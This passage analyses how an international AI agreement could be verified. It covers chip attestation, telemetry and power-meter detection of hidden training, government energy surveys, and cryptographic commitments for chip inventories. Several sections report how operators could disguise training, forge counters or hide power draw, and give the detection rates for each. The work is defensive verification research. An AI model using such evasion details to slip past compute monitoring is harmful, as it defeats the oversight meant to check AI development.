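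Software may be able to close the gap. *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes a tool that collects signed evidence from H100s and has Nvidia's service verify it. The restriction therefore seems to come from Fleet Intelligence, not the chip. Fleet Intelligence also leaves out machines in confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data during processing, although Nvidia has other attestation tools for those machines.

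Nvidia makes the chips, certifies their keys, publishes the reference values and runs the service that checks chips against them. Other companies rely on that service too. In Intel's attestation scheme for machines that combine an Intel processor with an Nvidia chip, Intel's service checks the processor and Nvidia's checks the chip. According to a wiki page from the IETF, an internet standards body, anyone can look up the reference values online, so an inspectorate could run the comparison on its own computers. It would still have to accept Nvidia's word that a key belongs to a genuine chip and that a reference value describes harmless firmware, which a rival of the United States might refuse to do.

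AMD's tool, AMD SMI, and Huawei's, npu-smi, read power, temperature and utilization much as Nvidia's NVML does. Google gives utilization figures to customers who rent its TPUs. An inspectorate could therefore obtain raw readings fairly easily from all four companies, but it would have to convert them to a common format.

Proof of identity is harder to standardise. For each type of chip, the inspectorate would have to establish whether it has its own private key, who certified the key and who publishes the reference values. Google also runs most of its TPUs itself, so it would be vouching for chips in its own data centers. Washington would have to rely on Huawei to vouch for its chips, as Beijing would with Nvidia. If a chip had no usable key, the agreement would have to rely on labels, seals and inspectors instead.

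### Telling what a chip is doing

Verifying an agreement that restricted the training of new AI models but allowed states to run existing ones would require knowing how states used their chips. Telemetry may help because the two activities load a chip differently. Training takes about three times as much computation as running the model on the same amount of text, because the chip must also calculate how to adjust the model.

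*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested how much an observer could learn from nine standard counters in NVML. These record power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and similar quantities, but nothing about the model or its data. The researchers read the counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Of these, 867 trained a model, 352 ran a finished model and 185 did other work, such as scientific simulation and video processing. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts readings into categories, to separate training from everything else.

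The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, but it recognised between 43% and 87% of the hardest disguised training workloads, which were of previously unseen kinds.

The 98.2% figure overstates how well the classifier would work in practice, because most of the runs in the study were training. The classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of the other runs as training. Suppose an inspectorate watched 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 were training a model. At the study's error rates, it would flag 989 of those and about 3,000 of the 99,000 chips doing something else, so three quarters of the alarms would be false. The inspectorate could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but it would then miss more of the real training.

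Large training runs should be easier to recognise because they occupy many chips at once and the chips must exchange data constantly. In tests on machines with several chips, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training. However, those machines had at most eight chips, while the largest training runs use tens of thousands.

Fleet Intelligence would not reproduce these results as most customers run it, because by default it takes one reading a minute. It can take one a second, but 100,000 chips would then produce 900,000 numbers every second from the nine counters alone. Running the classifier at the site and sending out only its outputs would make more sense.

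All of the study's figures hold only if nobody can alter the counters. Rahman and Tajdari state that an operator with enough control over the software could return forged values. They list three protections that a real system would need: a way to read the counters that the operator cannot tamper with, a hardware signature on the readings in transit, and proof that the monitoring program is the approved one. Nvidia's documentation for Fleet Intelligence does not indicate that it has them. Until somebody builds and tests these protections, the 98.2% measures only how informative unaltered readings are.

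The condition is less of a problem for a cloud company that monitors its own customers. Customers may control the programs that run on a rented chip but usually not the underlying machine, so the cloud company can trust the counters. A national authority could use such monitoring to enforce domestic rules. It would be much less useful to a foreign government, because the cloud company, the authority and the customer might all want to hide the same thing. The foreign government would want a second measurement from equipment outside the operator's control, such as a power meter. The researchers made a small check of this kind on a desktop computer, comparing the chip's power readings with those of a smart plug for 49 workloads.

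### A public observatory for telemetry

One proposal would let researchers work on these problems before any treaty exists. Publicly funded computing centers would publish telemetry from their chips in a shared archive, labeled with what each chip was doing. Researchers anywhere could build classifiers, attack them and compare results across different hardware. The archive could later include measurements of network traffic and the chips' electromagnetic signals.

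The proposal suggests starting with Alps, a public cluster in Switzerland with more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. A Swiss research project used Alps to develop the language model Apertus and has released both the finished model and its training data, so there would be fewer secrets to protect. Individual researchers can label their runs but have only a few chips, and frontier AI companies, which have the scale, would probably not publish the labels.

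The existing evidence is limited by its small scale. Rahman and Tajdari's entire data set comes from about 117 chip-hours, which 10,000 chips would complete in 42 seconds. An archive from Alps could be used to test whether the classifier still works when thousands of chips train one model together. It would be less useful for testing hardware attestation in Fleet Intelligence, because Alps's GH200 chips belong to the Hopper generation.

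The proposal includes several objections to its own approach. The idea was inspired by a volunteer network that monitors Europe's Galileo navigation satellites, but satellites broadcast to everyone, whereas a data center's readings stay inside unless the operator releases them. The operators that volunteered would be the ones nobody is worried about. A company might also join to look cooperative, then argue that voluntary reporting was enough and binding verification unnecessary.

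The author answers that the observatory is meant to develop methods and a common standard, and that verifying rivals' behaviour would come later. That is a fair answer to the point about volunteers, because a classifier has to learn from honest, labelled data before anyone can use it on doubtful data. But it does not address the risk that companies would use the voluntary scheme as a substitute for a binding one. Restricting the archive to public research centers, at least at first, would reduce that risk, because AI companies could not then gain credit for taking part.

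## Power metering at data centers

An inspectorate can own an electricity meter, seal it and attach it to a cable outside the computers, so its readings, unlike chip telemetry, do not pass through the operator's software. A meter that samples fast enough can show that chips are probably training a model, and even a slow one can show that a new data hall has started up. Both kinds give at most a rough count of the chips.

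### Where a meter can sit

Electricity reaches a chip through several levels of equipment, and a meter can go at any of them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes these levels at a 150-megawatt site where Meta runs about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. The site has five buildings, each with four data halls, and each hall has three main switchboards.

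| Position of the meter | What it covers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Everything the site buys from the grid, including power for cooling | Power the site generates itself |
| Main switchboard | About 3 MW, or a third of a hall with its cooling | Which racks use the power |
| Power panel | Up to 197.5 kW, or about four racks | How the racks share it |
| Rack | 36 chips with their processors, switches and fans | What each chip draws |
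| Cable supplying a chip | The current to one chip | Anything about the other chips |

Metering at the grid connection is cheapest because a site needs only one or a few meters. But these meters also measure the power used for cooling, which rises in hot weather, so a warm week can look like extra computing. Meters at the 60 main switchboards would have the same problem on a smaller scale, because Meta plans for about a tenth of each switchboard's power to go to cooling and other mechanical equipment. Meters at the racks would leave out the building's cooling, but the site would need about 2,300 of them.

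Racks like these already have meters in their power supplies, but an inspectorate could not use the readings without correction. Ardestani and colleagues found that the readings were consistently too high, probably because the supplies are designed not to under-report. Meta corrects the readings against more accurate sensors at the panels. High readings are safe for an operator trying not to overload a circuit, but they would lead an inspectorate to overestimate the number of chips.

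### How many chips a power reading allows

Let P be the power that reaches the computers, after subtracting cooling. Each switched-on chip, together with its share of the server, draws at least p_idle when it has no work and at most p_full when it is fully loaded. The total for N chips therefore lies between N × p_idle and N × p_full, which gives:

P ÷ p_full ≤ N ≤ P ÷ p_idle

Meta provisions 49.2 kW for each 36-chip rack, or about 1.37 kW per chip at full load. For idle servers, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume 20% of rated power, based on laboratory measurements. They also test 30%, and industry experts told them it could reach 50% where operators keep servers ready to answer users quickly. If the computers at a site draw 100 MW, the limits are:

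| Idle draw as a share of full load | Fewest chips | Most chips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73,000 | 366,000 |
| 30% | 73,000 | 244,000 |
| 50% | 73,000 | 146,000 |

(Rated power adds up the maximum draw of every component, so it is higher than the power Meta provisions. On that basis, 20% would be about 0.4 kW per chip, which is close to the middle row.)

In the first row, the upper limit is five times the lower one. This ratio equals p_full ÷ p_idle, so it would be the same at a site of any size, and a more accurate meter would not reduce it.

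Even the lower limit on the number of chips depends on a power cap that the operator sets. Meta planned to cap its GB200s at 960 watts each, and later found that it could raise the cap to 1,020 watts. The chips can use up to 1,200 watts, and at that setting a rack needs 56.2 kW and the minimum for 100 MW falls to 64,000 chips. An inspectorate that could not check the cap would have to use 64,000. It would also need to know the type of chip, since 100 MW could instead supply about 90,000 fully loaded H100s.

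Busy chips also draw different amounts of power depending on the task. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, measured Nvidia's B300, which has a limit of 1,100 watts. It drew 36–53% of that limit on some image-processing tasks and 95–97% on another. Even if every chip at a site were proven to be working, a chip count based on power would still be uncertain by a factor of two or more.

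Readings over a longer period narrow the range of possible chip counts, provided the same chips stay switched on. The highest reading gives the best lower limit, and the lowest reading gives the best upper limit. If the 100 MW site dropped to 60 MW on a quiet night, the upper limit would fall from 366,000 chips to 220,000.

The calculation is more useful for disproving a declared chip count than for producing a replacement. A state that declared 50,000 GB200s at this site would have to explain the reading, because that many chips could draw only about 78 MW even at the highest setting. Declarations of 100,000 and 200,000 would both be consistent with the reading. The check is also weaker when a site is lightly loaded. If the highest reading were 60 MW, the inspectorate could not dispute any figure above about 38,000.

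### Switched-off chips and new halls

A chip that is switched off draws no power, so neither limit includes it. An operator could keep 50,000 spare chips in a storeroom or in unpowered racks without changing the meter reading. Only a registry and a physical count can cover these chips.

The site's electrical supply limits how many chips could run at full power at once. With 100 MW for its computers, the site could run about 73,000 GB200s at Meta's setting, even if it had more in storage. But it could get more computing from the same supply by running more chips below their maximum power, where they are more efficient. Ardestani and colleagues projected that a fixed power budget would deliver 9% more computing with chips set to 1,000 watts than with fewer chips set to 1,200.

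Switching on a new hall is much easier to detect. A hall at Meta's site has about 4,150 chips, which would add 1.1 MW if they were all idle and 5.7 MW at full load. Readings at the hall's own switchboards would jump from almost nothing. At the grid connection, a rise of 1.1 MW is about 1% of a 100 MW load, so weather and changes in workload could hide it for some days. But idle chips draw power all night, so the lowest nightly reading would stay higher from then on.

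The size of the power increase doesn't determine the number of chips, since about 830 busy chips could also draw 1.1 MW. Its date is more useful, because the inspectorate can compare it with the registry. If power rose on 3 March and the registry showed no delivery to that site since January, inspectors could visit the hall and ask what caused the increase.

### Measuring how much computation took place

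An agreement might cap the amount of computing a state does as well as the number of chips it has. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared computation could be consistent with the power readings. They assumed that the meter was perfect and that the operator had done the work it declared.

The difficulty is that the energy used per operation varies with the number format, the values the chip multiplies and the voltage at which it runs. On an Nvidia A100, the researchers measured from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Even if the inspectorate could confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation could use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

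The inspectorate therefore has to accept any energy total that honest work could have produced, and some of that energy might have gone to something else. The amount of undeclared work this allows is at most:

(uncertainty in the declared work's energy + uncertainty in the idle energy) ÷ lowest energy per undeclared operation

The undeclared work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. With both limits applied, undeclared work could reach at most 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, when declared work takes up 42% of that capacity. About 0.90 of the 1.16 comes from uncertainty about the declared work and 0.26 from uncertainty about idle power. The figure can exceed 1 because the declared capacity is for 16-bit operations, while undeclared work might use 8-bit numbers, which an A100 can process twice as fast.

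The 1.16 figure is an upper bound that real chips may not be able to reach. In a practical test, the researchers hid 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true worst case for this chip, under these assumptions, lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

More information lowers the ceiling a great deal. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

| What the inspectorate knows or assumes | Undeclared work it cannot exclude, as a multiple of capacity |
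|---|---|
| Power readings and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| It re-runs the declared work on its own chips | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much energy per operation as the language-model computations tested | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout and never cold | 0.059 |

The ceiling can drop to 0.34 only if the inspectorate knows the clock speed at which the operator's chip ran, and Kimpson and colleagues say there is no deployable way to observe it. If the clock speed is unknown, re-running the work leaves the ceiling at about 1. The two lowest figures also depend on assumptions that a rival state would not be obliged to meet.

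All the measurements come from the built-in energy counters of A100s, a chip from 2020. A meter on the supply cable would also measure the power used for cooling and lost in conversion, which would add to the uncertainty. The researchers do not extend the result to a whole data center, so their work does not support using 0.059 times the number of chips at a site as a limit.

### Recognising training by its rhythm

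Power readings are much more informative about whether a site is training a model. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate for a fraction of a second, then exchange results, and their power draw drops during the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second. Answering users' requests does not produce such a regular cycle, because the requests arrive and finish at different times.

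Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that looks for this beat in five minutes of readings and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. They tested it on simulated power data, with 200 examples of a site dominated by training and 200 of a site dominated by a model answering users. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected at least 96% of the undisguised training runs.

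This detection method requires a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second, and to 32% when the meter averaged over a full second, because that averaging smooths away a cycle that lasts about a second. The rack meters at Meta's site average over one second, and Meta records the result only every few seconds, so they would be too slow and an inspectorate would need to install its own.

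A false-alarm rate of 1% would also set off about three alarms a day at an innocent site, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over a day, with about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per run. The most effective concealment method they tried escaped detection in 73% of five-minute periods, but the combined test caught 87% of those runs within a day. In an experiment with a small language model, this method required 93% more compute to train the model equally well.

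The main weakness is the simulated data. The training half follows published measurements of real systems, but the researchers designed the other half themselves and have not checked it against a working data center. Other regular activities, such as running a model on a large batch of documents, could also trigger an alarm. Honest operators may smooth out the power pulses completely, since large swings can damage equipment and disturb the grid. Meta reports that it has eliminated the pulses on a large training cluster. An agreement that relied on this method would need rules on smoothing.

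### Measurements on real chips

Two studies have recorded the current to a real chip, in both cases an Nvidia H200. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the chip's supply cable and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen. It was almost as accurate when they kept only one reading in 256.

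The researchers then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48–88% under the fourth, which an additional rule raised to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

The clamp is harder to forge than the on-chip counters that Rahman and Tajdari used, but someone has to open the server to fit it. At a site with 100,000 chips, an inspectorate could realistically do this only for a sample.

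*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a program that learned what the declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and flagged everything else. From 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training. It also found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds.

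The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time. The test is therefore weak evidence of the false-alarm rate on a busy chip, which could be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 chips.

The method also depends on a reliable recording of the declared work. When the recording left out idle periods, the program raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. But if training takes place while inspectors make the recording, the program may later miss training and give no sign of a fault. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recording, spread it over several sessions, and then test the monitor with work they know to be training. The model in this study had only 168 million parameters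 and ran on one chip, so nobody knows whether the method would work for a company that serves many large models at once.

### Why the pattern says more than the total

Power readings can detect training reliably but bound the amount of computation only loosely, because the two tasks use different parts of the reading. To estimate the amount of computation, the inspectorate has to divide the total energy by the energy used per operation, which can vary by a factor of two even for a known number format. Estimating the number of chips has the same problem, because a busy chip draws about five times as much power as an idle one.

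The timing of the power cycle does not depend on how much energy each operation uses. If every operation used twice as much energy, the power would rise, but the cycle would still repeat once a second. This timing can therefore reveal training even when the size of the run is unknown. The simulated detector cannot estimate a run's size either, so it would be of limited use for an agreement that allowed small runs and banned large ones.

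An inventory mainly requires amounts of compute, which power meters measure poorly. A cheap meter that takes infrequent readings would be enough to check a declared chip count and detect a new data hall. Meters that take frequent readings would be worth their cost only if the agreement also restricted training.

### What governments already collect

On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a yearly survey of every American data center designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expects 1,400 replies to the new Form EIA-872, each taking about nine hours to prepare. The first survey would run in 2027, and the public can comment until 26 January. The notice does not list the questions or specify whether operators would have to answer.

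The EIA would publish only combined figures, under a law that keeps survey responses confidential. The US government would probably need separate legal authority to give a treaty partner the figures for individual sites.

Grid authorities are also starting to register large users, because data centers can strain the network. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of an American legal report, says the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a rule requiring utilities in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, to register users of 50 MW or more. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that in October the US Energy Department asked for a way to track continuously whether such projects open, shrink or get cancelled. The department wanted the tracking in order to charge the cost of new power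 stations to the customers responsible for them.

Under a 2024 regulation, the European Union already requires data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use and other figures to a database once a year. The EU publishes totals.

At Meta's full-load figure, these thresholds correspond to about 370 chips for the EU database, 730 for the American survey and 37,000 for the grid register. The groups of 5,000 chips that worry Scher and Thiergart would need about 7 MW, so the survey should include them but the register would not.

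All this reporting is far slower than a live feed. The 2027 survey will ask about the previous year, so a data center that opens in January 2027 would first appear in the 2028 survey. A meter that took two readings a second would produce about 63 million readings in its first year. Utilities commonly bill large customers from meters that record every 15 or 30 minutes. Such a meter could reveal a new hall within days, but its readings are too infrequent to show the one-second cycle of training.

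### Sites that generate their own power

A meter at the grid connection shows only what a site buys:

site's total use = power bought + power generated on site − power sold

If a data center uses 100 MW and its own gas turbines supply 60 MW, the grid meter reads 40 MW. An inspectorate that mistook this for the total would accept a declaration of about 26,000 GB200s, although the data center could be running well over twice as many. Batteries add a smaller error by shifting grid purchases from one hour to another.

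A site that generates all its own electricity might have no grid meter and never appear in a utility's register. The proposed EIA survey should still include it, because the threshold depends on the equipment the site is designed to hold, not on the electricity it buys. The survey will include the site only if the operator replies or the agency already knows the site exists.

For a declared site, the simplest solution is to put the meters at the main switchboards, where power from the grid, turbines and batteries combines. Inspectors would have to trace the cables to make sure none bypassed the meters, and repeat the check after any building work. They could also compare the readings with the site's gas deliveries, or with data from the turbines' emissions monitors, if there are any. For an undeclared site, the turbines may be the best clue, since they need a fuel supply and give off heat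 that a satellite can detect.

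## Reporting less: totals, threshold flags and cryptographic commitments

Registries, chip telemetry and power meters could together give a rival a daily picture of every data center in a country. Most of that information is irrelevant to whether the state is keeping an agreement, and some would be useful in a war or trade dispute.

### What a detailed feed would expose

An adversary could use a declared list of sites to choose targets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that armed forces which depend on AI chips will not want an adversary to know where all the chips are. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are less worried, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The risk probably depends on the site. A large commercial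 data center is hard to hide anyway, so keeping its location secret protects little, but secrecy could help protect a few racks at an air base.

A registry would also reveal expansion plans, because chips arrive at a new site before it opens. Utilization readings would reveal commercial demand. If one customer rented a whole hall and the hall's load fell by half, a competitor could guess that the customer's product was failing. At a defence site, a sudden rise in activity at night might warn of a military operation.

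Baker and colleagues consider data on how a state uses its chips much more sensitive than data on who owns them, because usage data can include AI models and their code. An inventory needs only ownership data, so an agreement limited to inventories should not collect usage data.

Verification can fail when the inspected party fears what else inspectors will learn. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would learn about his security apparatus and help foreign powers attack him. A method that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else would entirely avoid this conflict between verification and secrecy, they add, but no known method quite does this.

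### Totals and what their changes reveal

The simplest way to report less is to send the rival only a national total, much as the OPCW sends states redacted declarations. Outside estimates of chip sales would reveal only a large error in that total.

A total reveals more if the state reports it often. If the national figure rises from 1,200,000 chips to 1,240,000 in a week, someone has installed about 40,000 chips, or more if the state also retired some. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would add only about 21,000 in a week, so the jump is conspicuous. The new chips would fill about ten halls like Meta's and need roughly 55 MW. Few sites could take that many at once, and satellite images may show which of them has a newly finished building. By combining the two totals with the images, a rival could learn roughly where the new site is, how big it is and when it opened.

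A quarterly total would hide the site much better, because its 40,000 chips would be only an eighth of the ordinary growth over three months, which is about 309,000 chips. But just before each new total arrived, the old one would omit 20% of the stock, so a longer interval makes the figures less useful even though they are safer to share.

The state could instead send weekly totals three months late. The delay protects its plans, since the rival learns of the new site only after it is running, but not the location, because the building will still be there when the totals arrive.

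Rounding can hide a jump in the total, but it closely reveals the true figure each time the rounded one changes. If the state rounds to the nearest 100,000, it reports both 1,200,000 and 1,240,000 as 1.2 million, and the jump disappears. About a week later, the true total passes 1,250,000 and the reported one changes to 1.3 million. The rival then knows the true total to within about a week's growth. At 21,000 chips a week, this would happen roughly every five weeks.

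Random noise has a similar weakness. Suppose the state adds a random error with a standard deviation of 30,000 to each weekly total. The difference between two weeks then has an error of about 42,000, enough to hide the new site. But the site stays open, so a rival can average the totals over many weeks. If the stock is otherwise steady, comparing the average of the ten weeks before the site opened with that of the ten weeks after cuts the error to about 13,000, which is low enough to reveal the 40,000 chips. Using the same random error every week would be worse, because it would cancel out of every difference.

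Noise also gives a state an excuse for exceeding a limit. If the limit is 1,250,000 and the reported total is 1,270,000, the state can say the noise caused the excess.

None of this helps a country with a single large data center, because its national total is a report on that site.

### Threshold flags

A threshold flag is a yes-or-no report of whether a quantity has crossed an agreed limit. A device at the site would store the limit, say 50,000 chips, and take the current count from the registry or from hardware attestation. Once a day it would compare the two and send a signed, dated message reading "below" or "above". It would have to report even when the count is below the limit, because otherwise the recipient could not tell a compliant site from a broken device.

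While a site's flag stays at "below", the recipient cannot tell whether the site has 5,000 chips or 49,999. It can still calculate a maximum, since twenty such sites have fewer than a million chips in total. That maximum may be far too high to show that a country is within a national limit, so a treaty might need one flag for the whole country, which requires someone to combine the sites' figures.

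A crossing reveals much more, because on the day the flag changes, the recipient knows that the site has about 50,000 chips and can look for the delivery in satellite images. Extra thresholds narrow the range further. If the recipient could set the threshold, it could find any count up to 131,071 with 17 questions by halving the range each time. The agreement should therefore fix the threshold and allow changes only by consent.

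Baker and colleagues similarly point out that a test of an AI model that returns only "pass" or "fail" can leak little secret information. But the recipient cannot check a one-word answer, and has to trust the device's program, its signing key and the count the device receives. A flag based on a power meter would be especially weak, because power only loosely limits the number of chips.

The state also has to trust the device, which might secretly send more than one word. If the two sides examined it in turn, whoever had it last could tamper with it. Harack and colleagues suggest a shared facility where engineers from both sides examine such hardware at the same time. Inspectors could also test an installed device by temporarily lowering its limit below the known count and checking whether the flag changes.

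### Sealing data now and opening it later

A state can use a cryptographic commitment to hand over its full inventory in a form that nobody can read yet. The method relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short string called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly recover the data from its hash or find two inputs with the same hash.

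Hashing a chip count alone would not hide it. If a site has at most 200,000 chips, the recipient can hash every number up to 200,000 in under a second and see which one matches. The site therefore adds a long random value, r, to the data, m:

commitment = hash(r, m)

The site sends the commitment and keeps r and m. To open it later, the site reveals both, and the recipient hashes them and compares the result with the commitment. The site cannot substitute a different count, because it would need another input with the same hash.

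The random value has to be long enough to prevent guessing. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) illustrates the method with a list of missile silos, each followed by a ten-digit random number. With 300 silos, there are 3 trillion combinations of silo and number, which a few modern graphics cards could try within an hour. A 256-bit random value would make guessing infeasible.

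One commitment to the whole inventory would force the state to open everything or nothing. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, solves this. With four sites, the state first makes a commitment for each, c1 to c4, and then hashes them in pairs:

a = hash(c1, c2)

b = hash(c3, c4)

root = hash(a, b)

The state sends only the root. To open site 3, it reveals that site's data and random value, plus c4 and a. The recipient calculates c3, then b, then the root, and checks that the root matches the one it received. It learns nothing about the other three sites. Opening one entry out of 100,000 takes only 17 extra hashes, or about half a kilobyte.

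### The warhead escrow

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a hash tree for North Korea. The United States had wanted a full declaration of the country's nuclear sites and weapons at the start of talks, which North Korea could see as handing over a list of targets. Under the proposal, North Korean diplomats could instead bring a single hash on a piece of paper. The hash would commit them to a complete declaration, which they could reveal site by site as the talks progressed.

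The tree has a fixed place for each of the 151,200 points on a map grid of North Korea, although the researchers expected only 100 to 200 sites. Places without a site hold a commitment to "nothing here". Each site's entry has two layers, so the state can reveal that a storage site exists and wait until just before an inspection to reveal how many warheads it holds.

Because the places are fixed, North Korea cannot add a site after being asked about it, so the United States can test whether the declaration is complete. If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it names the coordinates and North Korea opens only the entry for those coordinates. If the entry lists the site, inspectors can visit it later. If the entry is empty, North Korea has to accept a special inspection.

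This would suit data centers well. An equally fine grid around China would have about 8 million points, and opening one would take 23 hashes. But a rival could ask about every industrial park in turn, so the agreement would have to limit the number of questions. Each question also reveals where the rival has suspicions, which may endanger its sources.

### A site that commits every day

The same design works inside a data center. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and its tree has one fixed place for each serial number in the national registry.

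1. Each morning the inspectorate publishes a fresh random number. Philippe and colleagues include such a number so that a state cannot prepare its commitments in advance.
2. Each night the site records which chips it holds and in which racks, builds the tree, and signs the root together with the inspectorate's number and the previous day's signed root. The chain of roots prevents the site from rewriting an earlier day.
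3. The site sends the signed root. A year of roots takes up about 12 kilobytes, and the inspectorate can read nothing in them.
4. Inspectors arrive without warning and draw 300 of the site's chips at random, as they might when auditing an open registry. The site opens those entries, and the inspectors check them against the latest root and then look for the chips.
5. The inspectors also pick some chips in the hall and ask the site to open their entries. An entry that reads "not here" exposes an undeclared chip.
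6. Finally, they choose a few past dates and have the site open the same chips' entries for those days, to compare with shipping records.

The site also needs a numbered list of commitments to its chips' serial numbers, so that the draw includes only chips it claims to hold. The random numbers for the draw should come from a source that neither side controls. Patton and Podvig suggest either the EuroMillions lottery or a public service at the University of Chile that generates random numbers partly from earthquake signals and Santiago's public transport. An independent source also protects the site, because inspectors could otherwise ask for whatever interested them most.

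The arrangement resembles the mailbox declarations at nuclear fuel plants, except that inspectors read only the entries they draw. Monthly inspections would open at most 3,600 entries a year, covering under 4% of the site's chips. Inspectors could still learn about other sites from these entries, for example if one shows that a chip arrived from elsewhere.

A commitment is secure only as long as its hash function is. Researchers have broken an older function, SHA-1, by producing two different documents with the same hash. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, which also helps if each state distrusts the other's standard. Placing two hashes side by side prevents a state from changing its data as long as either function remains secure, but a flaw in either one might expose the data.

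### Proving that a hidden total is under a limit

Spot checks show that individual entries are true, but a treaty may limit the total. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) already discussed sealed inventories for this kind of limit, applied to warheads.

Patton and Podvig describe how a state can use simple commitments to show that its missile count is within a limit without revealing the count. In their example, a state has 300 missile silos and promises to load no more than 100. It publishes a list of 200 cryptographic commitments, each to the name of an empty silo. Every six months, the state reveals the names behind two randomly drawn commitments and opens the door of one of those two silos for commercial satellites to photograph.

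If the state loaded 150 silos and listed 50 of them as empty, each demonstration would have a 25% chance of exposing it. The state could cheat more safely by listing 50 empty silos twice. The draw opens two entries to catch this, but they have only a one in 400 chance of naming the same silo. The six-month interval is meant to limit how much the state reveals. Patton and Podvig count 20 disclosed silos after a decade, but opening two entries each time would bring the number nearer to 40.

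The method also requires that everyone can count the 300 silos from space. For chips, that count would have to come from a complete registry. A state with 100,000 registered chips could then promise to keep 60,000 in sealed storage and prove by random openings that no more than 40,000 were in use.

A zero-knowledge proof can do without the random draw. It convinces the recipient that a statement about sealed data is true without revealing the data. For a total, one standard approach uses commitments that can be added while still sealed:

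C = g^m × h^r

Here m is the number of chips, r is a random value, and g and h are public numbers. The calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a very large prime, and nobody can be allowed to know how g and h are related. Multiplying the commitments of two sites gives g^(m₁+m₂) × h^(r₁+r₂), which is a commitment to the sum of their chips. The recipient can therefore calculate a sealed national total from the sealed site figures.

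Suppose the limit is 1,500,000 and the hidden total is 1,240,000. The state has to prove that the difference, 260,000, is not negative. It writes the difference as 21 binary digits, commits to each one, and proves that each is a 0 or a 1 and that together they make up the difference. If the total were 1,540,000, the difference would be −40,000, which no combination of such digits can produce. Each site's count needs the same kind of proof, or the state could enter a site with −100,000 chips.

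The recipient learns only that the total is within the limit. If the state sends a proof every week and one week cannot produce one, the recipient also learns when the total crossed the limit, as it would with a threshold flag. With a proof, however, the recipient can check the calculation instead of trusting a device to do it.

Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, describes a working prototype for a related task. Each time a state moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, it sends a commitment to the new record and a proof that the change follows the treaty's rules. One rule might be that a certain rail journey takes 72 to 80 hours. If a blizzard delays the train by a day, the state cannot produce the usual proof and must flag an exception and explain it.

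Each proof took about 37 minutes to prepare on one rented server and less than a thirtieth of a second to check. A data center that received 12,000 chips a quarter and proved each arrival separately would need four such servers working almost continuously. Running both an American and a Russian hash function takes up much of the preparation time. A function designed for these proofs could need less than a hundredth as many steps, but both states would have to trust it.

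The prototype proves that each change is legal but not that the total is under a limit, so a chip agreement would need both kinds of proof. It also leaks some information when the other side asks to open some fields. For example, if a record shows a repair in Texas, the previous record must also have placed the warhead in Texas. Perry notes that satellite observations could also help a rival guess which records belong together.

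### Computing on secret inputs

In joint computation, several parties calculate a result from figures that they keep secret from one another. Suppose three cloud companies want to give their government a total without revealing their own counts. A company with 50,000 chips splits that number into three random parts, such as 71,000, −38,000 and 17,000. It keeps one and gives one to each of the others, and they do the same. Each company adds up the three parts it holds and announces the sum, and the three sums add up to the total. (Real systems use remainders here too, so that a part reveals nothing about the size of the number.)

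The result itself can reveal a state's private figure. If only two states calculate their combined total, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. They should calculate a yes-or-no answer instead, such as whether both are under the limit.

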